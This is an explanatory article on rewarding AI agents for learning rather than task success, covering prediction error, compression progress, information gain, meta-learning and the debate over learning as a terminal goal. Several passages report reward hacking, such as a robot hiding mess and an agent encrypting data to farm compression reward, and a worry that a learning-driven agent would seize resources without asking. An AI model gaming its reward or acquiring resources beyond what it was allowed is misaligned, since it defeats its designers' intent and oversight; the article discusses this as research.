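# Learning ability instead of task performance as an AI's long-run objective: arguments and objections

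## What does it mean to make learning the objective?

An AI system that learns from experience needs some measure of success. Its designers usually pick a task, such as winning at chess or answering exam questions, and score the system on how well it does. Some researchers propose scoring the learning itself: how much the system's predictions of the world have improved, how much it has found out, or how quickly it picks up new skills. In the modest version of the proposal, learning is only a training signal for a system built for some other purpose. In the ambitious version, the finished system keeps pursuing learning as its objective for as long as it runs.

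### Agents, rewards and goals

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. This system is called the *agent*, and what it observes and acts on is its *environment*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each situation. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the environment is the flat, including the furniture and dirt, and "turn left at a wall" could be part of the policy. After an action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

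*Task reward* is a score for how well the agent does a task that its designers chose. A vacuum cleaner, for example, might earn a point for each gram of dust in its bag. *Intrinsic reward* is a score that comes from the agent's own learning or experience rather than from success at an assigned task. OpenAI's *Evolved policy gradients* gives the example of a beginner on the violin, who can hear without a teacher whether the sounds are getting better. Since intrinsic reward does not depend on a task, designers can use it before they know what the agent will be for. It can drive an agent to acquire a skill that becomes useful only later, as *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* points out.

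Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, calls a signal exogenous if its definition takes no account of the agent. For example, a correct exam answer earns the same mark whoever writes it. Rewards for learning are endogenous, meaning that they depend on the agent's internal state, so the same lecture can bring a large reward to a novice and none to an expert. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a plan for research on curious agents, concludes from this that the difficulty of useful tasks should grow with the agent's abilities.

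*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cleaning robot that hides the mess instead of collecting it. Such cases illustrate *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. Under such a scheme, according to the entry *Goodhart's Curse* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the number of lines tracks real productivity even less than it did before.

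A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to something else. In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek describe a student who studies only to qualify for a profession. The job is the student's terminal goal, and good grades are an instrumental goal. In most AI systems, learning is instrumental, as the grades are for the student. The ambitious version of the proposal would make learning a terminal goal.

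### Knowing more, learning faster and getting better at learning

"Reward the agent for learning" can mean that the agent should know more, learn faster, or get better at learning. Suppose three learners take two courses of equal length, with a test scored out of 100 before and after each course.

| Learner | First course | Second course | Final score | Points gained in both courses | Change in gain from first to second |
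|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 to 82 | 80 to 82 | 82 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 40 to 70 | 40 to 70 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 40 to 45 | 40 to 65 | 65 | 30 | +20 |

A judge of final performance picks A, who knows the most. A judge of learning picks B, who learned the most, whereas A learned almost nothing in either course. A judge of improvement in learning picks C, who gained 5 points in the first course and 25 in the second, while A and B each learned the same amount in both.

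A reward for improvement favours C, which is odd because C was never the best learner and learned less than B even in the second course. The case for C rests on the trend. If C's gain grew by the same amount again, C would go from 40 to 85 in a third course, past both B and A. But two courses are little evidence of a trend, and the second may simply have suited C. Improvement in learning also can't continue indefinitely on a fixed scale. At the same rate, C would have to finish a fourth course at 105, on a test that stops at 100.

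Final performance and learning are more similar as objectives than they appear in the table. For one learner in one course, the starting score is fixed, so whatever raises the final score raises the gain by the same amount, and both objectives favour the same behaviour. They favour different behaviour when the learner can choose what to study. It then does best to retake courses it has already mastered if it is rewarded for final scores, but to avoid them if it is rewarded for gains. Gershman derives a similar result for an agent whose reward is its own prediction errors. Once the goal is fixed, the agent behaves as it would under ordinary reward, but it chooses goals differently.

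The technical terms do not correspond to these distinctions. *Learning progress* is the fall in an agent's error, or the rise in its skill, over a period of learning, so B's 30 points are learning progress. Other authors use the term differently, and *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that the literature has ways of measuring it but no agreed definition. Two related quantities are measured in bits, the unit of information. *Information gain* is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. *Compression progress* is the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of the data it has seen. For example, someone who notices that a long list of numbers is the list of primes can store the rule instead of the list.

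*Learning ability* is how much skill an agent gains on new tasks from a given amount of experience and computation. B has the highest learning ability on the two tests, and C's is growing. Researchers who want to increase it use *meta-learning*, training in which an outer process improves how an inner process learns. In Stanford HAI's *How to Make Artificial Intelligence More Meta*, the computer scientist Chelsea Finn recommends training a system on diverse problems instead of highly specific tasks, so that it finds their common structure and can use it on new problems.

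A person may also have knowledge without the matching skill, such as understanding the physics of swimming without being able to swim. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built this difference into their classification of artificial motivation, which the survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises. They distinguish knowledge-based systems, which are rewarded for how well they model the environment, for example for improving their predictions, from competence-based systems, which are rewarded for what they can do.

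### Three claims about learning

The *instrumental claim* is that learning helps an agent reach whatever other goals it has. The *training claim* is that a reward for learning produces more capable agents than task reward alone. The *final-goal claim* is that learning should be the agent's terminal goal. People often offer evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

Hardly anyone disputes that learning is useful as a means to other goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Lugano and the main theorist of artificial curiosity, argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that any intelligent system with future goals should try to compress its history of observations, because short explanations of the past usually help to predict what comes next. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagrees with Schmidhuber about the final goal but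 agrees with him here. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, he lists improving one's own cognition among the strategies that serve almost any goal. He adds that agents who share a strategy need not value it as a goal, just as a traveller can take a taxi to the airport without developing a taste for taxis.

The training claim can be tested by experiment, and the answer can differ between settings. Schmidhuber argues for it as a way to save computation. A sufficiently general learner would discover on its own that curiosity is useful, if it is, but the discovery might take a huge amount of computation, especially where external rewards are rare. Designers can avoid this by building curiosity in. He explicitly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. He also writes that the real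 goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside, so learning is still a means in this argument.

Neither of the other two claims implies the final-goal claim. A school can grade students on progress without wanting them to become adults who care only about progress. However, means sometimes become ends. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek count curiosity among the values that once served human reproduction and that people now hold for their own sake.

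The dispute is partly about the training claim but mainly about the final-goal claim. An agent that learns in order to do a task can stop once it knows enough to do it, but an agent whose final goal is learning has no such stopping point. If designers misjudged what the second agent would do to learn, they could not count on some further purpose to restrain it.

### Where the proposal came from

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates his first curious agents to 1990. A neural network learned to predict what the agent would observe, and the part that chose actions was rewarded in proportion to the network's errors. Large errors can come from patterns the agent has yet to learn or from noise it can never learn to predict. In Schmidhuber's example, red boxes contain learnable patterns and blue ones contain random noise, so a reward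 for errors would keep the agent opening blue boxes. In 1991 he switched to rewarding the expected improvement in prediction, which sends the agent to the next red box. A 1995 version rewarded the change in the agent's beliefs, and between 1997 and 2002 he had two learners play against each other, each trying to surprise the other. Schmidhuber reports that experiments with the systems from 1991 onwards showed that intrinsic reward can also speed up learning on external goals.

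Developmental robotics, which models robot learning on the growth of children, took up the same idea. Oudeyer and others let robots choose their own practice based on where they were making the most progress. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* describes how such robots begin with easy skills and move on to harder ones without anyone writing them a curriculum. The subject soon reached beyond engineering, and in 2014 *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues) introduced a collection of 24 articles that brought together psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists.

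It is less certain how the final-goal claim entered the discussion. On 3 October 2009 Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, he proposed there that the best and most moral utility function for an AI (the quantity it tries to maximise) would be the gain in compression of sensory data. Yudkowsky, a critic who was in the audience, tells much the same story in his 2016 talk, and both versions come from him. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live, and its reporter noted Schmidhuber's remarks on music, caricature and the boredom of a robot in a dark room, but recorded nothing about a goal for AI.

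Schmidhuber's own papers come close to the proposal. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) says "the agent's goal should be" to act so as to find new regularities that it can quickly learn. The 2010 paper allows for "purely creative agents", whose only reward is intrinsic. Both passages describe an agent that is possible under the mathematics, but neither recommends this goal for powerful AI. The claim that Schmidhuber made that recommendation rests on Yudkowsky's recollection.

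*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) applies the older theory to agents that run on large language models. It draws four requirements from that theory: a model that makes predictions, continual updating of the model from experience, a reward for improvements to the model, and actions chosen to earn that reward. In *Position*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that existing measures come too late to guide an agent's choices, because they show how much a system has learned only after it has made the effort. They want systems that can estimate in advance where progress is likely.

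### The case for and the case against

Supporters start from the weakness of task reward. Designers cannot capture everything they want in a score, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI some mismatch between the formal objective and the developers' intent is inevitable. Designers also cannot list every task the system will one day face. Zhou and colleagues observe that an agent with a single task reward often struggles with new tasks, and they want agents to be ready for unforeseen challenges. A reward for learning requires no such list. It stops once the agent has mastered something, so the agent has reason to move on without a human assigning the next task. Herrmann and Schmidhuber hold that truly open-ended learning depends on this independence. Supporters of learning as a final goal can also point to how such an agent would behave. If science and art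 are by-products of the search for compression progress, as Schmidhuber maintains, an agent with that goal would spend its time on activities that people already admire.

Opponents answer that a reward for learning is one more formal objective, and that Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to any task score. Yudkowsky replied to Schmidhuber in 2009 that a machine could collect compression progress by encrypting simple data and then revealing the key to itself. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) added two caveats about the drive for compression progress. Zhou and colleagues also doubt task reward, but they do not think the usual intrinsic rewards cure its narrowness, because an agent can overfit to the one environment it explores. A more serious objection is that the definition of learning progress contains nothing about human welfare, whereas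 JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek maintain that an AI will have a good effect on humanity only if its terminal value is benevolent. Learning also consumes resources. *Artificial Agency Program* recommends that an agent short of sensors, memory or computing power relax whichever limit most holds back its future learning, subject to cost. A laboratory robot with that preference might request a better camera, but opponents worry about an agent that could get what it wants without asking.

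## How can learning be turned into a reward?

Supporters and opponents of the proposal both assume that a machine can measure its own learning. Researchers have tried five main measures: prediction error, learning progress, compression progress, information gain and competence progress. These measures can rank the same experiences quite differently.

### Schmidhuber's two-part design

Schmidhuber's agents have a *model*, which predicts what the agent will observe, and a *controller*, which chooses what the agent does. The model learns from whatever data arrive. The controller is an ordinary reinforcement learner whose reward is the improvement in the model. Designers can choose the kind of model and reinforcement learning.

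In the version that *Driven by Compression Progress* describes, the two parts run side by side. At each step the controller acts, observes the result and collects any reward that has arrived. Meanwhile the learning part goes through a slower cycle:

1. It scores the current model on the history of observations so far.
2. It trains the model on that history.
3. It scores the new model on the same history.
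4. It sends the controller the difference between the two scores as a reward.

Both scores have to come from the same data. A student who gets 80% on an easy test and 70% on a hard one a month later may still have improved, but only the same test given both times would show it. The cycle can take many steps, so a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, and the controller has to work out which action that was. If the agent also has a task, designers can add the task reward to the reward for learning, with a weight that sets how much learning counts.

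### Prediction error and the noisy TV

In the 1990 version, the controller's reward was the size of the model's mistake:

reward = |observation − prediction|

Other versions square the error. Either way, an agent can keep getting reward from pure noise, as with Schmidhuber's blue boxes. Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. If it knows the coin is fair, it predicts 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 on every toss. The table compares the coin with a pattern the agent can learn and a fact it already knows.

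| What the agent visits | Error on each of four visits | Total reward for prediction error | Total reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.4 |
| Known fact | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets the most reward from the coin, although it learns nothing there. The difference grows with time, because the agent gets 50 points from every hundred tosses but almost nothing from the pattern once it has learned it. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a television that shows random static and holds the agent's attention forever.

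Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish two forms of the noisy-TV problem. The television may already be on somewhere in the environment, or the agent may have a remote control that lets it produce noise at any time. Schmidhuber points out that errors also persist when the model lacks the computing power to learn a real pattern.

### Learning progress

A reward for learning progress replaces the error with the fall in error:

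reward = error before learning − error after learning

The agent earns rewards of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15 from the pattern in the table, a total of 0.4, and nothing from the coin. These rewards always add up to the first error minus the last one, so the agent cannot earn more than its first error from any one source, however long it stays.

The sums are tidy only because the errors in the table have no random variation. A real agent's errors vary randomly, so it has to average them. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, trace one common method back to Oudeyer's robots, which compare the average squared error over a recent period with the average over an earlier one. Longer periods smooth out more of the noise, but the reward then reacts more slowly when learning starts or stops.

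Schmidhuber's 1991 systems instead used a second neural network to monitor the predictive model. In one system, the second network estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and the controller's reward was the change in that reliability. In the other, the second network learned to predict how much training would change the model's output. Training on random noise changes the output in all directions, but these changes cancel out in the long run. The second network could learn this, and the controller then stopped seeking out the noise.

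Researchers disagree about how to treat falling performance. Suppose the pattern in the table suddenly changes and the error jumps from 0.1 back to 0.5. By the formula above, the agent loses 0.4 points and has a reason to leave, although there is now something new to learn. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes ignoring the sign, so that a change in either direction counts as progress. The agent would then earn 0.4 points from the jump and stay to relearn the pattern. However, chance fluctuations would no longer cancel out, and Linke and colleagues warn that designers probably don't want to reward a model for getting worse.

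### Compression progress

Compression progress is also a difference between before and after, but its unit is the bit:

reward = length of the old description − length of the new description

Both descriptions must reproduce the agent's whole history exactly. Suppose a sensor has recorded 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. The raw record takes 1,000 bits. A program that writes "01" five hundred times might take 100 bits, so an agent that discovers the rule receives a reward of 900. If the digits came from a fair coin, there would almost certainly be no program much shorter than the record, and the agent would receive almost no reward.

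Unlike a reward for falling error, this reward depends on the size of the model. A model that memorised the 1,000 digits would reproduce them perfectly, but it would be as long as the record, so the agent would earn nothing for it. The agent can also earn the reward by finding a pattern in old data, without any new experience. *Driven by Compression Progress* includes a variant that also counts running time. Halving the time counts as much as saving one bit, so the agent earns three bits for a program of the same length that runs eight times faster.

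The reward depends on which patterns the agent's compressor can find. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, but a very short program generates all of them. An agent with only statistical tools would treat the digits as random and move on, while one that can search for programs might find a large reward there. No general method finds the shortest program for every record, so every real agent misses some patterns. Measuring the reward also takes a lot of computation, because testing a model on the whole history takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber reports that practical systems have looked only at parts of it.

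### Information gain

For information gain, the agent needs an explicit list of hypotheses with a probability for each. The reward is the change in these probabilities, which statisticians measure with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

reward = sum over all hypotheses of new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a coin either always lands heads or is fair, and the agent considers the two equally likely. If the coin lands heads, the agent's probability that it always does rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the reward is 2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3), or about 0.08 bits. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the reward is 1 × log₂(2), or 1 bit. Before the toss, the agent expects heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4, so its expected reward is 3/4 × 0.08 + 1/4 × 1, or about 0.31 bits.

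Once tails has come up, the agent knows that the coin is fair, so further tosses bring no information gain. A reward for prediction error would still keep the agent watching, because it can't predict the next toss. The agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, so its expected total information gain was at most 1 bit.

The agent can also calculate the expected gain before it tosses the coin, so it can use this signal for planning. A *knowledge-seeking agent* is an idealised agent whose only goal is to maximise this expected gain. But the calculation can mislead the agent if its list of hypotheses leaves out the truth. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, neither hypothesis is true, yet the first tails convinces the agent that the coin is fair.

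A large neural network has too many possible settings for exact calculations of this kind, so researchers look for approximations. Linke and colleagues show that in one simple case, where beliefs follow a bell curve of fixed width, the reward is proportional to the squared change in the learner's estimate. They use this result to justify treating the change in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a rough measure of the change in its beliefs.

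### Competence progress on self-chosen goals

Competence progress rewards skill instead of knowledge. The agent sets itself a goal, practises, and keeps track of how often it succeeds:

reward = recent success rate − earlier success rate

Suppose a robot is rewarded for increases in its success rate, and it makes ten attempts at each of three goals. It touches a block every time. It stacks two blocks once in the first five attempts and three times in the last five. It never manages to stack ten. Its success rate rises by 0.4 for stacking two blocks and stays the same for the other goals, so it should keep practising with two. Once it can stack two reliably, the reward stops, but by then it may be ready to learn to stack three.

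Competence progress depends on tests of success, and a robot that sets its own goals may also judge whether it has met them. Designers who distrust those judgments can use a *sealed audit*, a fixed test that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. Competence progress differs from *empowerment*, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence its later observations, because an agent can have a lot of influence without improving at anything.

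### Comparing the signals by experiment

Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a deliberately simple test. It resembles a *bandit* problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines. Each action draws a number from one hidden source, and a separate predictor for each source keeps an estimate of its average. After a draw, the predictor corrects its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × error

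The aim is to keep the average squared error across all predictors low. The agent can't see this average, because it gets one number from one source at a time.

One version of the test had four sources. Two gave random numbers around a fixed average, one drifted slowly, and one never changed. A good agent soon chooses the random and constant sources less often and keeps returning to the drifting one. In a second version, the researchers swapped the sources without warning after 50,000 steps. A third version had eight sources that drifted at different rates and with different amounts of noise, and one occasionally made large jumps. The team tried about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings and ran each 200 times.

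The researchers left four of the rewards out of the main results because they did poorly. One was the absolute prediction error, the signal that fails on the coin toss. The most reliable rewards measured the *amount of learning*, meaning how much a predictor changed, whether or not it improved. A very simple one was the change in the estimate, which equals the step size times the error. But these rewards worked well only with what the researchers call *introspective* predictors, which adjust their own step sizes to learn faster when they are making progress and slower when they are not.

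A rough calculation with the noise levels from the four-source test shows why the step size matters. If every predictor has a fixed step size of 0.1, an agent gets a reward of about 0.08 per step from watching a random source and about 0.06 from watching the drifting source, so it prefers the random one. If the predictors instead cut the step size to 0.001 on the random source and raise it to 0.5 on the drifting one, the rewards become about 0.0008 and 0.15. The agent then prefers the drifting source, which it can keep learning about.

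The noisy-TV problem is thus partly a problem of how the model learns. Linke and colleagues argue that if a system can detect that a predictor is trying to learn noise, the predictor can use the same information to slow its learning, and the reward needs no special correction. However, their test leaves out much of what makes exploration hard. Every source is one action away, whereas a robot in a building may have to cross several empty rooms before it finds anything to learn. They chose this simple setting so that other difficulties would not obscure the comparison.

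Hou and colleagues tested a reward for learning progress in richer environments, with images as observations. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two neural networks. One predicts the next image. The other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update:

reward = estimated log error before the update − log error now

On random static, the two terms are about equal on average because the update did not help. The method uses an estimate of the old error because any one earlier version of the model may have done well by luck. Comparing directly with that version would then give a negative reward even though the agent had learned something.

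The paper also contains a theorem about an idealised form of the reward. If the noise follows a bell curve and the model's fit to the data depends only on its average squared error, then the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward rises and falls with information gain. But the inequality only limits how large the information gain can be for a given reward, and does not guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain.

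In the first of three experiments, the agent saw handwritten digits, some followed by a predictable image and others by a random one. The reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 steps. Another method, which tries to estimate and subtract the noise, needed about 400 steps, and a method that rewards unfamiliar images never stopped rewarding the random ones.

The second experiment used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task. Learning Progress Monitoring reached an average of 1,347.6 places across three noise conditions, 7.6% more than the runner-up. Most of this lead came from the noisy conditions. Without noise, the method that rewards unfamiliar images came first with 1,276.1 places, while Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269, a figure inferred from the averages.

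For the third experiment, the team used three Atari games, each with and without noise, and added the game score to the reward for learning. In the noisy version, an agent that stood still saw a random photograph instead of the game. The new method had the best score in four of the six conditions. In Space Invaders, noise lowered the new method's score by 3.9% and reduced the score of the method that had done best without noise to zero.

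### Do people follow their own progress?

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, looked for the same signal in people. They analysed the choices of 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player saw a member of one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random, so this family was the game's noisy TV. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose which family to play with for 250 turns. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and gave the other 186 no goal. All players received one dollar regardless of performance.

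To find out what guided the choices, the team fitted a formula to each player's record:

value of a family = a × recent success + b × recent progress

Recent success is the number of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and recent progress is the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights *a* and *b* differ from player to player. The formula predicted choices better with both terms than with either alone for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others. This is evidence that people notice their own progress, but not that everyone seeks it, because the average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups and individual weights varied widely.

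Among players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of players who mainly sought out families on which they did badly. The second group spent more of their time on the random family, where they never stopped making mistakes, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error would. The researchers did not assign players to these groups, so some other difference between the players may explain the first group's better results.

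Expecting a test led players to spend 37% of their free turns on the random family, compared with 23% for the other players. They still learned slightly more overall and finished with 79% correct answers, compared with 76% for the others.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars found a similar pattern in a different game. Their participants tended to stay in an environment while they were making progress. When they left, their choice of the next environment depended on how new it looked and how much progress they expected to make. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, other experiments also suggest that people are more curious when they think exploring further is likely to teach them something.

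### Predicting progress before making the effort

An agent needs such expectations because it can measure its progress only after it has made the effort. For example, someone with ten unread books and one free afternoon has to choose a book before knowing whether it is worth reading.

One solution is to learn from experience which activities bring progress, as Schmidhuber's controller does. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) lists three difficulties with this. The right answer keeps changing, because a subject that was instructive last week may hold nothing new today. Each example may require a whole round of training to find out how much one subject teaches. And when a model improves after studying a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items helped. Exact planning with information gain avoids some of these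 difficulties, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether the record of past progress is enough to predict future progress. They represent the agent's knowledge and a new object together as one string of bits and imagine a search for shorter descriptions of it. A description consists of a model, which captures the patterns, and the remaining details. Ten extra bits of model usually save about ten bits of detail, so the total length barely changes. A breakthrough occurs when the total falls sharply, for example when ten extra bits save two hundred. The new object counts as interesting if more breakthroughs are likely, including ones that shorten the description of what the agent already knew.

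Suppose the search has covered all models of up to *t* bits, and the last breakthrough came at *m* bits. The main result is a theorem about the chance of another one:

chance of a further breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Each additional bit without a breakthrough halves the chance, so ten more bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The expected number of bits still to be saved falls at the same rate. The formula leaves out a correction that depends on the length of the string, so it describes how fast the chance falls rather than its exact value.

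The proof works by counting strings. Strings with the same patterns differ only in their random details, so each extra bit of detail roughly doubles the number of such strings. A string whose last breakthrough comes at *t* instead of *m* needs about *t* − *m* more bits for its patterns, which leaves that many fewer for details. Strings with the later breakthrough are therefore about 2^(t − m) times rarer, and an agent is correspondingly less likely to meet one.

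This argument depends on how likely each string is to begin with. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three assumptions:

- **Length prior:** The string comes from random typing, so shorter strings are more likely. The exponential fall holds.
- **Algorithmic prior:** A program comes from random typing and produces the string, so strings with short descriptions are more likely. The exponential fall holds here too, but the prospects are better. With 100 bits of possible savings left, a breakthrough is about 99 times as likely as under the length prior, and the expected savings are about 2,500 times as large.
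- **Speed prior:** Programs that run for a long time count as unlikely. The chance of a further breakthrough is then close to zero, because a quick search would already have found whatever there was to find.

In the theory, the time since the last breakthrough is measured in bits of model size. These bits can be converted into running time, but most of the resulting times are too long for any physical computer. The researchers therefore tested the idea on small programs in three very simple programming systems. They ran about 120 million programs in the first, 34 million in the second and 2.3 billion in the third, each for up to 100,000 steps. For outputs that several programs could produce, they recorded how much shorter the shortest known program became as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the number of steps since the last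 improvement grew. The speed prior looked less pessimistic than in the theory, especially in the second system, where no program finishes quickly.

If the result carries over to real learners, an agent should prefer whatever it has most recently made progress on. Many practical systems instead use the size of the latest improvement, which hardly matters in the theory. However, none of the experiments involved an agent that learns from the world, and the theorem describes strings drawn at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that living things and the weather are different, since each discovery about them tends to uncover further puzzles. In such fields, they expect a long record of discoveries to be a better guide than the date of the last one.

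## How can the ability to learn become the objective?

An agent earns rewards such as learning progress and information gain for each thing it learns, not for becoming a better learner. It could keep earning them while taking as long to learn the hundredth subject as the first. Researchers who want it to learn later subjects faster train its ability to learn directly, usually by meta-learning.

### Two loops

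In meta-learning, an *inner loop* learns one task, and an *outer loop* changes the learner so that the inner loop does better across many tasks. Suppose each task is a box with ten buttons. One button, chosen at random for each box, gives a point every time it is pressed, and the others give nothing. The learner gets 20 presses per box. A learner that always presses the same button averages 2 points per box, while one that tries the buttons in turn and stays with the one that gives points averages 15.5. An outer loop that selects only for points will therefore favour a learner that searches and remembers.

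In general, the outer loop maximises

J(w) = E over M ~ ρ of [r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], summed over T steps

Here *w* stands for the learner's settings, *M* is a task drawn from the distribution *ρ*, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step. E is the average over tasks and over chance events within a task. γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count slightly less. In the button example, γ is 1 and T is 20.

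Whether J favors learning depends on the number of steps and the distribution of tasks. With one press per box, both learners would earn 0.1 points on average, so the outer loop would not favor the one that learns. If the button that gives points were always among the first five, the outer loop could build that fact into the learner, which would then earn 18 points without being any better at learning in general. J therefore rewards both the learner's initial knowledge and how fast it learns more, and the designers influence the mix when they choose the tasks.

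### One trial in a maze

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used this objective to train a *recurrent* network, a neural network whose memory carries over from each step to the next. In their most demanding experiment, each task was a maze with a target somewhere in it. The agent had two attempts at each maze, which together made up one *trial*:

1. The program picks one of 1,000 mazes and clears the network's memory.
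2. At every step, the network receives the view ahead, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal that shows whether an attempt has just ended. It updates its memory and chooses a move. Each step costs 0.04 points, hitting a wall costs 0.001, and reaching the target earns 1.
3. The attempt ends at the target or after 250 steps. A second attempt begins in the same maze, with the target in the same place, and the network keeps its memory.
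4. After the second attempt, the program clears the memory and picks another maze.

The network's weights stay fixed during a trial, so whatever the agent learns about a maze is held in its memory. This learning within a trial is the inner loop. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the weights after a large batch of experience to raise the total reward per trial. The agent gets no bonus for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of work leading up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, explains that the agent explores because quickly learning about the maze raises its later rewards.

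On 1,000 new mazes, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and successful second attempts took 39.1. Memory saved about 13 steps, worth 0.53 points. In 8% of the mazes, the second attempt took longer than the first. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. When the researchers allowed five attempts, the last three took 43 or 44 steps, so the agent did not keep improving beyond the two attempts it had trained for.

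Duan and colleagues also compared their network with human-designed methods for playing slot machines with unknown odds. With 100 pulls on ten machines, the network won 83.5 times on average. The Gittins index, a formula that is optimal if the pulls never end and later wins count for less, won 82.8 times. With 500 pulls on 50 machines, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index won 463.7. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the formula. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

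In another test, the agents faced randomly generated decision problems with 140 unknown quantities. The network beat every hand-designed method when it had ten attempts per problem, but not when it had 100. Duan and colleagues think it did well in the short trials because it stopped exploring sooner, since ten attempts are too few to estimate so many quantities. An agent trained this way learns only as much as improves its results within a trial. Its success is therefore evidence that learning is useful, but not evidence that learning makes a good final goal.

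### What the training produces

The theoretical best learner for a known distribution of tasks is called *Bayes-optimal*. It starts with the correct probability for each task, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and picks the action with the highest average return. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three heads in four tosses, that is 4/6, or about 67%.

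Theorists had already argued that meta-learning pushes a network towards this ideal. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin, four were choices between two slot machines, and all lasted 20 steps. The team trained ten networks per task, and the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agent.

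The team also examined the networks' memory. For the coin, an optimal agent needs only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. They could translate a network's memory into these counts and get nearly the same outputs. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the network stores some equivalent sequences differently. The memories of untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's states about as well as those of trained networks did, so the match in outputs is the stronger evidence.

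Mikulik and colleagues expect the result to hold only if the network can represent the optimal strategy and training reaches it. With 50 slot machines, Duan's network could represent the optimal strategy, but training did not reach it. Larger tasks also rarely have a known optimal solution to compare a network's strategy with.

The later paper *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) questions whether designers want Bayes-optimal behaviour. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises only its average return, so it is indifferent between a certain 50 points and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. It also acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. The researchers changed the meta-training to make agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, and confirmed the effect in simple decision experiments.

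### A machine that rewrites itself

In *RL²*, an algorithm written by people runs the outer loop. A third loop could improve that algorithm, and a fourth could improve the third. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed replacing this stack of loops with a single program that can rewrite all of its own code.

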